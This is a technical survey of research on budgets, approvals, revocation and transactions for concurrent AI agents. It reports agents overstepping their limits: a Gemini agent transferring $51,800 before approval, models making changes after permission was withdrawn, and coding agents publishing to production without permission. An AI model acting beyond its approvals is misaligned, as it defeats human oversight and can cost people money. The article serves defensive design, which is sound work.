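Work that a parent has divided among subagents often comes back together. For example, a researcher and a fact-checker may both pass their results to a reviewer. Receiving those results does not necessarily give the reviewer the right to spend their unspent money.

Adding the balances from both results is wrong if they refer to the same money. If the researcher and the fact-checker worked from one $40 share and each passes on a reference to it, a reviewer that adds the two balances will count $80 when only $40 exists. Affine ownership can prevent such copying inside one program, but here the references arrive in messages from different programs.

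Zhu and Wang treat each unit of the budget as if it had its own number. Two shares can merge only if they have no numbers in common, and the merge must use up the old shares and create the new one in a single atomic step. A real system can store ranges of numbers instead of listing every unit.

The reviewer can also keep the shares separate and spend from one at a time, or it may need no money at all. Receiving another agent's results doesn't give the reviewer a right to that agent's budget.

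### Spending during a network split

A team might try to keep some money undivided, so that whoever needs it can spend it. Zhu and Wang prove that this can't work safely when a network failure separates the subagents. Suppose one unit is left, nobody owns it, and A and B can't reach each other. If either may spend the unit without asking, there are three cases to consider:

- Only A needs the unit, so A spends it.
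- Only B needs the unit, so B spends it.
- Both need the unit. A sees exactly what it saw in the first case, and B what it saw in the second, so both spend it.

In the last case, one unit pays for two purchases. Having the subagents decide at random doesn't help, because both may still decide to spend. The proof doesn't assume crashes or faulty records.

The team can avoid the problem through escrow, which means giving the unit to A before the split. B then has to wait, even if A never uses the unit.

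### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang proved their results by hand for an abstract version of the protocol, then tested parts of it in two ways.

Zhu and Wang first used a model checker, a program that checks every state a small system can reach. With two units, two agents and two epochs, it found 16,592 states and no violation. When they allowed refunds after a timeout, it found the fault within a few steps. But this model gave each unit a single location by design, so it could not have shown one unit in two places. A separate model of splits and joins could, but it had only 21 states. When they weakened its join check to accept outdated records of shares, four units turned into eight.

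The crash tests used two programs with separate databases, one for the budget and one for the payment gateway. Across ten scenarios, a program was killed nine times at chosen moments, such as just before or just after it saved a reservation. An independent checker found no violation in any saved state, but it did detect the overspend when the tests added refunds after a timeout.

The crash tests didn't cover joins or transfers between databases, so the evidence for those parts comes from the proofs and the small models. The tests used no language model or real payment service. Zhu and Wang work for Accentrust, which develops technology for governing agents. They did not release the test code with the paper, so other researchers can't yet repeat the tests.

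The guarantee also relies on several conditions that the protocol can't enforce by itself:

- The issuer creates each budget only once. If it issues the same $100 twice by mistake, agents can spend both.
- Databases keep what they have saved, and nobody can forge records.
- The gateway recognises repeats, refuses old epochs and reports outcomes truthfully.

The last condition is hard for an outside shop to meet. A service that provides receipts but can't prove that a payment will never happen may leave money in quarantine indefinitely. If an agent's own report is the only evidence, the ledger can still add up correctly while real spending exceeds the recorded amount.

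### Money that nobody can spend

The protocol protects the limit by making some of the budget unusable, including money reserved for subagents that have not started. If a parent reserves $20 for each of five subagents and starts only two, $60 sits idle.

Uncertain payments lock up more of the budget, because the amount reserved for each one stays in quarantine until it is resolved. The average amount in quarantine is the number of uncertain payments per hour, times the hours needed to resolve each one, times the amount reserved for each. With one uncertain payment an hour, four hours to resolve it and $10 reserved, an average of $40 of a $100 budget is in quarantine. Some of those payments will have gone through, so only part of the $40 is held unnecessarily.

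High cost estimates add to the problem. Khan calculates that a service with 1,000 sessions a day, at an average of 50 cents each, would spend $500 a day but tie up $3,000 a day on a prepaid account with the default estimates.

A faulty or malicious subagent can also lock up its whole share by starting payments and never completing them. Zhu and Wang recommend capping how much one subagent can reserve, dividing money according to expected need, and, for large payments, using services that can report the outcome. They also recommend showing quarantined and forfeited money separately from spending. Otherwise, a team could see $30 spent from a $100 budget and not understand why its agents can't buy anything.

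If the team still wants the item and the service accepts idempotency keys, resending the original request with the same key may be the quickest way to free the held money. Once the reply confirms the payment, the ledger can release any amount that wasn't spent.

Subagents that run in one harness with one database can avoid much of this by sharing a ledger. There are then no transfers to lose or shares to merge, though the harness must still count timed-out payments against the budget. Dividing the budget makes more sense when subagents have to keep spending while they can't reach a shared ledger.

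## Permissions and approvals that change before the action

An agent can break a limit even when there is plenty of money left, because some actions also need a person's approval. Suppose a manager approves a $60 refund on order 42, and an agent sends the refund a few minutes later. Three things can go wrong:

- *Withdrawn approval.* The manager withdrew the approval before the agent acted.
- *Wrong scope.* The agent refunds a different order or a different amount.
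- *Repeated use.* The agent refunds order 42 twice on one approval.

Many services can check that the target of an action hasn't changed since the agent read it. The agent reads order 42, notes its version number and sends that number with the refund. If the order has a newer version by then, the service refuses. This check can be atomic, and it prevents lost updates, but it doesn't catch these three failures. If an approval is withdrawn, the approval service's records change but the order doesn't. If the agent refunds order 99 by mistake, the check passes because order 99 hasn't changed. If the agent repeats a refund, it can read the order again first and send the new version number, which also passes the check.

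*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, includes an example of wrong scope. A manager approved a transfer of $43,650. The Gemini agent then found evidence that the amount should be $51,800 and requested approval for that. It saw that the request was still pending but transferred $51,800 anyway. The manager approved the larger amount about three minutes later, but the run got no credit because the task required approval before the transfer. In another run, a Gemini agent waited for approval of the $51,800 and got full credit.

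### The five parts of a justification

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, which requires at least one complete and current justification to cover the exact action at the moment it takes lasting effect. A justification has five parts. In this example, an agent is trying to change the status of support ticket 42, which is at version 7.

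| Part | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone with authority allowed the action and still does | Approval 3 is in force |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval are still true | The ticket is still at version 7 |
| Dependencies | Everything that had to happen first has happened | A required review is complete |
| Binding | The request matches the approved action exactly | The ticket, operation and new status are the same |
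| Eligibility | The agent's own part of the job is still active | Nobody has cancelled this branch of the work |

A premise behind an approval can fail even when the approval and its target haven't changed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an approved invoice whose vendor is then blocked, so the payment should no longer go through.

The service that carries out an action has to check its justification in the same atomic step, because the justification could change between an earlier check and the action (a time-of-check to time-of-use gap). Santos-Grueiro tested this on three small services with 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized actions. Rechecking only the target just before acting stopped three of the unauthorized actions. Checking the full justification atomically stopped all 12 and let every authorized action through. Safety was the same whether the service did all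 the checking itself or Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, first selected a justification for the service to confirm.

The rule does not limit how many times an agent uses an approval. If an approval should cover only one refund, the policy has to make the grant single-use.

### Combining two invalid approvals

A service might check the five parts one at a time and accept the action if *some* approval satisfies each part:

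for every part *p*, there is a justification *J* in which *p* holds.

Commit-time authorization puts the same words in a different order:

there is a justification *J* in which every part *p* holds.

Santos-Grueiro shows why the order matters. A manager gives approval 3 while the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then changes to version 8. The manager gives approval 4 for the new version and later revokes it, but nobody revokes approval 3.

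| Justification | Is the grant in force? | Is the premise true? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it names version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes, it names version 8 |
| Grant from approval 3, premise from approval 4 | Yes | Yes |

The combination passes a check that examines each part separately, even though no approval in force covers a change to version 8. This can happen without forgery because both facts are genuine and current.

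To stop the sink from combining facts that belong to different justifications, each service signs its facts together with an identifier for their justification, and the sink refuses any set with mixed identifiers. Santos-Grueiro proved, with a proof checker, that this works if the policy requires a premise, the services sign honestly and nobody reuses an identifier. A simpler option is to include the ticket version in the approval. The fault appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, so it may be rare in practice.

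The sink should also avoid refusing actions that are still authorized. If two managers each approve the same change and one withdraws, the other's approval is enough. A sink that checks only the approval the agent sent could refuse the change if that approval was the one withdrawn.

### When different services hold the approval and the resource

The atomic check is straightforward if one database holds both the approvals and the tickets. If they belong to different services, the ticket service can check that the approval is in force, but the manager may revoke it just after the check, before the ticket service acts.

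Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, much like the ones that set money aside:

1. The approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation. It names the exact action and the ticket version, carries a one-time number and expires after a set period.
2. The ticket service checks the reservation, then changes the ticket and marks the number as used in one atomic step.

If the manager revokes the approval between these steps, the agent can still use the reservation until it expires. In one test with a simulated clock, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10, set to expire at tick 12. The approver revoked the approval at tick 11, but the ticket service accepted the reservation through tick 12 and refused it at tick 13.

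If a reservation lasts for a time *τ*, and each service's clock is within *ε* of the true time, the agent can use it for at most

*τ* + 2*ε*

after the approval service issues it. With one-second reservations and clocks accurate to a millisecond, a revocation takes full effect within 1.002 seconds. To make it immediate, the approval service would need a way to cancel reservations at the ticket service, or the two services would have to commit together.

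Shorter reservations reduce this delay but may expire before the agent can use them. When 16 workers shared one client program, the typical wait between the two steps was 342 milliseconds, so almost no action finished within a 100-millisecond reservation. With a separate program for each worker, the wait fell to about 21 milliseconds, and over 95% of actions finished in time when the workers changed different tickets. When all 16 tried to change the same ticket, only one succeeded. Its change gave the ticket a new version, which made the other 15 reservations obsolete regardless of how long they lasted.

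The whole process took 47 to 57 milliseconds. CommitGate added less than one millisecond of that on average, compared with a simpler program that also used reservations. Adding approval checks to a system that has none would add more delay, but the delay is still short compared with the second or more that a model often takes to write a tool call.

### What revocation can stop

Revoking an approval can stop only actions that the sink hasn't yet committed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask whether revoking a task stops pending or in-flight calls as well as later ones.

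| State of the action | Effect of revoking the approval |
|---|---|
| The agent has not sent it | The sink refuses it, if the sink checks the approval |
| The agent holds a reservation for it | It may still happen until the reservation expires |
| The agent has sent it and got no reply | The agent may not retry, but the first request may still take effect |
| The sink has committed it | None; the team needs a refund or another correction |

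Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request that has had no reply, or reveal whether it succeeded, so the team still has to count the money as possibly spent. For services that accept idempotency keys, *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) defines exactly which requests a revocation blocks. The system records each submission in one database transaction, and a revocation blocks only requests that haven't yet been recorded.

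#### Signs that a revocation has worked

Software often reports that a revocation is complete when it has only begun. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a controller that cancels a task, revokes its access token and confirms that the agent's process has ended. All three steps succeed, but the agent has already put a message in a queue, and a worker elsewhere picks it up and completes a purchase.

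In Zhu and Wang's tests, cancelling the task or retiring its authority at the issuer did not stop work the agent had already scheduled. Adding a fence at the sink, which refuses anything under the retired authority, stopped that work. The fence works like the epochs that keep a returning subagent from spending reassigned money. Zhu and Wang also warn against shutting down every worker the task used, because some may be doing separate work under someone else's approval.

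Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when a revocation reaches a receiver but not the gateways that enforce it. Eight gateways checked agents' tool calls against stored permissions, and two receivers passed revocations on to four gateways each. Liu and colleagues blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways, then revoked the permission. Both receivers acknowledged and saved the revocation, so the sender's records showed success. Of 225 calls in total, 112 reached the four cut-off gateways, which allowed them all, and each of those 112 calls changed a file or a database.

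The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a repeat on newly set-up machines. These tests show what happens when this connection fails but don't measure how often it fails. The figure of 112 reflects only how many calls the researchers had assigned to those gateways.

Records from the sender and receivers could not have revealed the problem, because they look the same whether or not the gateways apply the revocation. A team needs confirmation from each gateway, and Liu and colleagues also recommend checking that no further changes occur. *Mandato* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, in which a gateway refuses actions when its information about revocations is older than a set limit. With a one-minute limit, a gateway cut off from updates could act on a revoked permission for about a minute. After that, it would refuse even actions that are still allowed.

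#### Actions that run during an approval pause

A person's rejection can also come too late to stop actions running in parallel. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause held back only its own branch. Any action running in parallel took effect while the person was still deciding, so a rejection could not prevent it. Khan also found actions that took effect after the framework had reported a run as cancelled.

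In tests with live models, an action took effect during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate is probably much lower in ordinary use, because the models made their changes one at a time on more natural customer service tasks, and the fault didn't occur there.

### Faults in released agent products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for faults that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code have since fixed. Each describes a lasting action outside what a person or policy had approved.

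In 12 of the 17 cases, the approval was for something other than the action taken, even though nothing had changed between the two. Some products recorded or displayed only part of a command, so the approval appeared to cover more than the person had agreed to. Others applied an approval to a different folder or machine. In the other five cases, something such as a file, a setting or the policy itself changed after the approval, and the product kept using the old approval.

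The two groups need different remedies. Checking again just before the action helps with outdated facts, but if the approval record leaves out half the command, a later check can't verify that half. Several of the fixes therefore changed what the product shows the approver or saves with the decision.

Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro left out some kinds of fault, such as errors in parsing commands. The 12-to-5 split may therefore not hold for other products, but it does show that wrong scope is a problem even without concurrent activity.

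### What agents do when an approval changes

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice that they have lost permission. Five models each worked on 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. Each task had two such changes, which makes 36 runs for each model and each of three setups:

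- The agent got no signal.
- The agent got a notice with the result of its preparation step.
- The agent had a tool for checking the current status.

The table counts runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorized change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
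| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's interface refused some of its requests under a cybersecurity rule.

The more capable models nearly always obeyed a notice. Qwen often sent its change together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only agents that checked it, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 34 of 36 runs.

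When the agents received no signal, some failures were unavoidable because the agents could not have learned that an approval was gone. But an agent could have seen 14 of the 36 changes by checking again with its ordinary tools. In those 14 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorized change 8 times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 9 times.

Newer models may check more often, but a permission or approval could still be withdrawn after their last check, so the service has to check as well. When it did, no unauthorized changes went through, as the design guarantees, and it refused no changes in runs where nothing had gone wrong.

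Benchmarks can miss these failures. Santos-Grueiro took three customer service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench and withdrew the customer's permission just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models made the change in all three runs. The benchmark gave all of those runs full marks because it checks only whether the final database is correct.

#### Publishing code after losing permission

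A longer test used OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents. The agents fixed old bugs in a widely used Python library, tested their work and published it. They had separate permissions for the production and staging versions, and were instructed to use staging if they lost permission for production.

The test withdrew the production permission after the agent had read it. When the publishing service checked only whether the code repository had changed, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published to production in all 12 of their runs, and the code passed its tests every time. When the service also checked the permission, none of these agents published to production. They switched to staging in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. The refusal didn't waste their work, though they might not have tried staging without instructions. The two smaller models rarely got as far as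 publishing, so their runs provide little evidence.

#### Approvals that a model can't recheck

LangChain's *human in the loop* describes a feature that pauses an agent before a sensitive tool call and saves the run until a person decides. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain then runs the approved call without checking whether anything has changed. In 23 runs that tested this, it made all 28 changes that had lost their authorization. With one check added before the tool call and another at the service, the same tests produced no unauthorized changes.

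LangChain resumes the saved call directly after the approval, without running the model again first, so a more capable model could not have prevented this.

An agent can also invalidate its own approval. All five models asked for two changes to the same ticket at once, and the approver allowed both while the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second was out of date. LangChain still made the second change unless the added check was in place to refuse it.

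That refusal may be stricter than the approver intended. The policy tied each approval to the whole ticket, so changes to fields the agent hadn't read also caused refusals. A premise that names only the relevant fields would avoid many of these refusals, but if it omits a field that matters, the check will miss changes to that field.

#### Conditions missing from the policy

In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) tested a similar system and measured what happens when the final check covers only part of the justification. A separate program altered the action or its authorization in 4,403 cases and left another 5,899 cases valid.

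| What the system checked | Invalid actions allowed |
|---|---|
| Everything, but only when it first authorized the action | 100% |
| At commit, only whether the action was the same | 60.5% |
| At commit, only whether the authorization was the same | 39.0% |
| Both at commit | 0% |

All four versions allowed every valid action. But on attacks that other researchers had written, Shu's full system allowed 25% of the invalid actions, and Shu's reconstruction of Santos-Grueiro's method allowed 44.5%. Santos-Grueiro objects that the reconstruction used a different policy and sink, and that the attacks include conditions outside the method's scope. These objections to the comparison are fair, but the results also show that even a perfectly timed check protects only the conditions its designers included.

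### One approval, several single-use tokens

To stop an agent from using an approval twice, a system can issue a token that works only once. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, show how an agent can still act twice. Suppose a user approves one transfer of $500:

| Step | Event | Transferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The approval system issues token 1 | $0 |
| 2 | The agent uses token 1, and the reply gets lost | $500 |
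| 3 | The agent asks for permission to make the transfer again | $500 |
| 4 | The system sees that token 1 is used and issues token 2 | $500 |
| 5 | The agent uses token 2 | $1,000 |

Each token worked only once. The mistake was in step 4, where the system tracked tokens but not the approval behind them.

Xu and colleagues tested how often agents would make such a second request by giving three families of models 282 high-risk actions and making the outcome of each uncertain. In 10,152 runs, the agents repeated an equivalent request 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% after a lost reply, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent.

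Every test run had an uncertain outcome, so agents in ordinary use would repeat requests much less often. A repeated request does no harm by itself, but a system that tracked only tokens issued a new token for every repeat, and so did four published authorization systems in a separate test.

#### Issue, prepare and commit

Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of each approval.

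| Step | What the system does | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Creates one record for the action and the user's confirmation, or returns the existing record | A second token for the same approval |
| Prepare | Marks the record as in use and assigns an idempotency key, in one atomic step | Two agents acting on the approval at once |
| Commit | Marks the record as finished when a receipt with the same key arrives | Uncertainty after a crash about what is finished |

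The agent makes the transfer between the prepare and commit steps. If the reply gets lost, the record stays in the prepared state, and the agent can only retry with the same key. Revocation works only before the prepare step. An approval that allows five uses has a record with five slots, and each slot goes through the steps separately.

CapLease gives the agent a signed description of what the user approved. Xu and colleagues compared it with an ordinary server ledger that used the same three steps but gave the agent only a reference to the record. When the receiver recognized repeated keys, neither version allowed duplicate transfers or other duplicate actions, even in tests with simultaneous requests, crashes and delegation to other agents. The protection therefore comes from the lasting record and its atomic updates, and a team could get it from a database it already runs. The three steps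 took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

#### Receivers that ignore keys

The record can't prevent every duplicate by itself. If the agent's program crashes before it saves the bank's receipt, it sends the request again after restarting, and a bank that ignores keys transfers another $500. Xu and colleagues confirmed in a test that such a receiver produces duplicates.

If the receiver can't recognize repeated requests, the system can guarantee that it starts the action only once, but it has to give up automatic retries. In that case, Tong and colleagues' system keeps the amount reserved and neither retries nor issues a replacement.

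#### Two descriptions of one action

CapLease also has to detect when two requests mean the same thing. An agent might first ask to "pay Acme $500" and then to "transfer 500.00 USD" to Acme's account number. If the system compares the text, it will treat them as two different actions.

Xu and colleagues wrote rules for each tool that convert requests to a standard form. They tested the rules on 324 pairs of requests with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects. With the rules, the system failed to match 0.9% of the equivalent pairs, down from 13.9%. It never matched a pair with different effects, an error that could have blocked a legitimate action.

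The user's confirmation needs a stable identifier too. If the system treats a repeated confirmation message as a new decision, one click can authorize two transfers. If the user does want a second $500 transfer, the system should ask for a new confirmation.

Zhou and Zhang note that an agent might also switch tools or split a request into parts after a timeout. Rules that standardize one request at a time would probably not detect that two transfers of $250 repeat one for $500.

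## Agent tasks as transactions

A ledger or an approval check covers one action at a time and enforces only the conditions that somebody has written down. A broader approach would be to run each agent's whole task as one transaction. If those transactions were serializable, meaning the result was the same as if the agents had taken turns, any condition that each agent preserves when it works alone would also hold when they work concurrently, even if nobody had written it down.

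### Two correct agents and a faulty copy

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of servers. Each program runs from an image, a packaged version of its code. A faulty update had left some programs on a bad image, and agent A had to find and repair them all. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial copy that later receives a small share of real traffic, for one of these programs, called geo. B was supposed to use whatever image geo was running.

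| Step | Event | Programs on the bad image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lists the programs and finds three to repair | Three |
| 2 | B reads geo's image, which is still the bad one | Three |
| 3 | B creates the canary from that image | Three and the canary |
| 4 | A repairs its three programs | The canary |

Both agents reported success. A's final check listed the canary, but A judged it outside the task. The canary had no traffic yet, so nothing would have looked wrong until the next release sent real users to it.

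Running the agents one after the other, in either order, could not have produced this result. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had gone first, A would have found four programs to repair. Giving each agent its own objects to change would not have prevented the problem, because they already changed different objects. As in write skew, each agent read something that the other then changed.

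### Why ordinary transactions suit agents badly

Locking and optimistic validation would both prevent the faulty canary. However, databases use them on transactions that differ from agents' work in three ways.

Database transactions usually take milliseconds, but an agent may reason for minutes and work for hours. Holding locks that long would keep other agents waiting, and if validation failed, the whole task would have to be repeated and the tokens paid for again.

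Agents also read broadly, searching whole code repositories and listing whole clusters to find their way around, and another agent could change anything they read. When Lyu and colleagues ran the canary tasks with locks, both agents held read locks on much of the cluster, and each then needed to write something the other had locked. The system aborted B to end the deadlock, and B had to restart. With optimistic validation, A's repairs conflicted with B's first survey of the cluster. B lost about 32 seconds of work, although only one fact in that survey mattered to its task.

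Finally, a database can hold back a transaction's writes or undo them. An agent on a live cluster has no private copy to work on, and it often has to see what a command did before choosing the next one. Some effects, such as a sent email, can't be undone.

In *Position*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that whether locking or optimistic validation is better for agents depends on how often the agents conflict and whether waiting is worse than repeating work.

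### Letting the model repair the conflict

Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, relies on something an ordinary transaction lacks, which is a model that can judge whether a conflict matters. It works as follows:

1. *Fixed order.* CoAgent ranks the agents before they start. The final result should match what they would have done one after another in that order.
2. *Declared reads and writes.* Every tool call declares which objects it reads and writes. When an agent reads an object, it gets a version that includes changes by earlier-ranked agents and leaves out changes by later-ranked ones.
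3. *Notification.* If an earlier-ranked agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notice to the later agent's context. The model decides whether the change matters and repairs only the steps that depended on it.
4. *Inverse actions.* Most writes take effect immediately, and each has a registered action that reverses it. If an earlier-ranked agent's write arrives late, CoAgent can undo the later-ranked writes to that object and put them all in the right order.
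5. *Waiting.* An action with no inverse, such as a payment, waits until every earlier-ranked agent has finished.

In the canary example, A repaired geo and CoAgent notified B, which corrected the canary's image with one command and kept the rest of its work. The two tasks took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when run one after the other and 31.8 seconds when run with no coordination.

Notices go only from earlier-ranked agents to later-ranked ones, because otherwise the agents might never finish. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 8, agent A has to set *x* to half of *y*, and agent B has to set *y* to half of *x*. If each agent were notified of every change, each new value would make the other agent recalculate, and the numbers would keep shrinking. If A ranks first, A sets *x* to 4, B sets *y* to 2, and both stop because A isn't notified of B's change.

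#### Results on ten workloads

Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks from office work and server maintenance. They designed the second task in each pair to conflict with the first, and ran each pair ten times with DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model.

| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | Only 13% of runs ended correctly |
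| Locking | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Optimistic restart | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per run, at 1.83 times the token cost |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | The model misjudged a conflict in 5% of runs |

Optimistic restart was slower than taking turns because the agents kept repeating work. The differences would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because agents that rarely touch the same things would seldom have to wait or restart.

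#### What the guarantee depends on

In five of the 100 runs, CoAgent delivered the notice but the model misjudged whether the change affected its task. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the proof that CoAgent's runs are serializable assumes the model makes none. If the model had an independent 5% chance of misjudging each conflict, a job with ten conflicts would have about a 40% chance of at least one mistake.

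The proof also assumes that every tool correctly declares what it reads and writes. A general command line can't do this, so CoAgent doesn't let its working agents use one. Instead, a second agent builds narrower tools for them on request. If one of those tools reads something it hasn't declared, CoAgent won't send a notice when that thing changes.

Even if both assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the final state, after every agent has finished and dealt with its notices. Until B's repair, the cluster contained a canary with the bad image. That did no harm, but a condition such as "total spending never exceeds $100" must hold at all times.

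CoAgent avoids this problem for payments by making agents wait. If A ranks before B, B can't pay for anything until A has finished its entire task, even if the budget covers both. With a shared ledger, B could pay as soon as it had reserved the money.

### Compensation and its limits

CoAgent's inverse actions build on the saga, which the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains that a saga splits a long transaction into short ones and pairs each with a compensation, a later action that reverses it as far as possible. If the third short transaction fails, the system compensates for the second and then for the first.

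In a saga, other agents can see a step's effect and act on it before the step is compensated, so reversing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. Compensation can also come too late to keep agents within a limit. If a team overspends by $20 and gets a refund an hour later, the final total is correct, but the team was over its limit for an hour.

Compensating for an action is often not the same as restoring what was there before. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

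- The system has a full record of the earlier state.
- The agent can put that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it.

A refund usually fails the last condition, because the seller has already seen the order.

Restoring an old state can also destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later edits. A procedure that merged the versions kept those edits if they were in a different paragraph from the agent's, and made no automatic change if the two sets of edits overlapped.

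Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 servers that agents can connect to. They classed 115 as irreversible, more than half of the 203 tools outside the safest class. These draft ratings are based on the broadest effect each tool can have. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only half of the new ratings matched the drafts, and most of the others were higher.

Software that compensates automatically must identify which actions have an inverse. The system in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensation for it. Raising an error instead would interrupt many harmless calls. But this is wrong for a tool that sends email, which has a side effect and no compensation. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

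### Undoing, delaying and holding back

If a system can't reverse an email, it can at least delay sending it until the rest of the job has succeeded. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a runtime that sorts the effects of tool calls into three main classes:

- *Reversible.* The action runs immediately, and Atomix compensates for it if the transaction aborts.
- *Bufferable.* Atomix holds the change, such as a write to a local file, and applies it when the transaction commits.
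- *Irreversible.* Atomix holds the whole call and tells the agent that it is in a queue. The action happens only on commit.

The paper's main example is an agent that books a hotel, a rental car and a flight, and then emails a confirmation to the traveller. The flight booking might fail even if the hotel and car bookings succeed.

| Action | Before the outcome is known | If the flight booking succeeds | If it fails |
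|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Booked | Booking stands | Atomix cancels it, for a fee |
| Rental car | Booked | Booking stands | Atomix cancels it |
| Flight | Requested | Booking stands | Nothing to cancel |
| Email | In the queue | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

A saga without this queue could send the email first and then be unable to recall it. Atomix can't avoid the hotel's cancellation fee, so it reports the fee as a remaining effect of the aborted transaction.

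A drawback of the queue is that the agent can't use the result of an action that hasn't happened yet. For instance, if the agent needs the receipt number from a non-refundable payment to arrange delivery, the payment and the delivery booking can't belong to the same transaction.

#### When a transaction may commit

The orchestrator, the ordinary code that coordinates the agents, first has to seal the transaction. Sealing means that every call has returned or been cancelled and the transaction will add no more reads or effects. Atomix aborts a transaction that tries to add either after sealing. Without sealing, Atomix could send the email while a late booking was still under way.

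The transaction must then wait for earlier work on the same resources. Atomix gives each transaction a number *e*, with higher numbers for later transactions, and keeps a marker called a frontier for each resource *r*. The frontier can reach *e* only after every lower-numbered transaction that touches *r* has finished. A sealed transaction may commit only if

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e* for every resource *r* that it read or changed.

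Suppose the trip is transaction 7, and the agent chose the dates from a calendar that transaction 5 is still editing. The calendar's frontier can't reach 7 yet, so Atomix holds the email. If transaction 5 changes the calendar, transaction 7 has relied on outdated data, so Atomix aborts transaction 7, cancels the bookings and discards the email. The agent can then try again with the new dates.

#### Tests with faults

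Mohammadi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on 30 customer service tasks and gave each tool call a 30% chance of a fault. With Atomix, 57% of the tasks succeeded without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes, compared with between 0% and 7% for most of the other methods.

The exception was checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state after a fault and continues from there. It ended cleanly on 16 tasks and Atomix on 17, which is not a statistically significant difference (*p* = 1.0). The two methods also tied on the full set of 114 tasks. The tests therefore give no reason to prefer Atomix for recovery from faults alone.

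The methods differed more on actions that can't be undone. In 500 trials, an agent made a request to send an email during a transaction that later aborted.

| Method | Emails sent that should not have been |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 of 500 |
| Saga | 400 of 500 |
| No transactions | 500 of 500 |
| Atomix, with email in the wrong class | 300 of 500 |

Atomix also sent all 500 emails it should have. Two other methods that hold emails back didn't send any wrongly either, once Mohammadi and colleagues had configured them for the email tool. The zeros mainly confirm that the queue works, since an email can't go out before the code releases it. The last row shows that the protection depends on how the developer classifies each tool.

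In a combined test with four agents, conflicting changes and occasional faults, 84% of Atomix's runs were clean. Optimistic validation reached 82% and locking the whole workflow reached 81%, so the differences could easily be due to chance. But the lock made agents wait much longer, and optimistic validation made them redo rejected work.

### Two irreversible actions at different services

Atomix can't guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both fail. Suppose a transaction includes a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable theatre ticket. On commit, Atomix has to release one purchase before the other. If it buys the flight and the theatre then turns out to be full, the traveller is left with a flight they can't refund and no theatre ticket.

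Reversing the order only changes which booking the traveller might be left with. Sending both calls at once doesn't help either, because the airline can accept while the theatre refuses. If the theatre is asked beforehand whether seats are available, someone else can still take the last one before the purchase.

The problem disappears if both services support binding holds. The runtime first requests a hold from each. Once both have granted one, neither can reject the purchase, so the runtime can confirm both purchases and resend any confirmation that gets lost. If either service rejects the request, the runtime cancels the other hold at no cost. Programmers call this pattern try-confirm-cancel. It is similar to a hold on a payment card and makes each purchase reversible until the last step.

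No layer above the services can make that promise, because only the theatre can stop other customers from taking the seat. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that ordinary web services and mail servers don't provide such a protocol. If a release keeps failing, Atomix stops and records what has and hasn't happened, so a person can deal with it.

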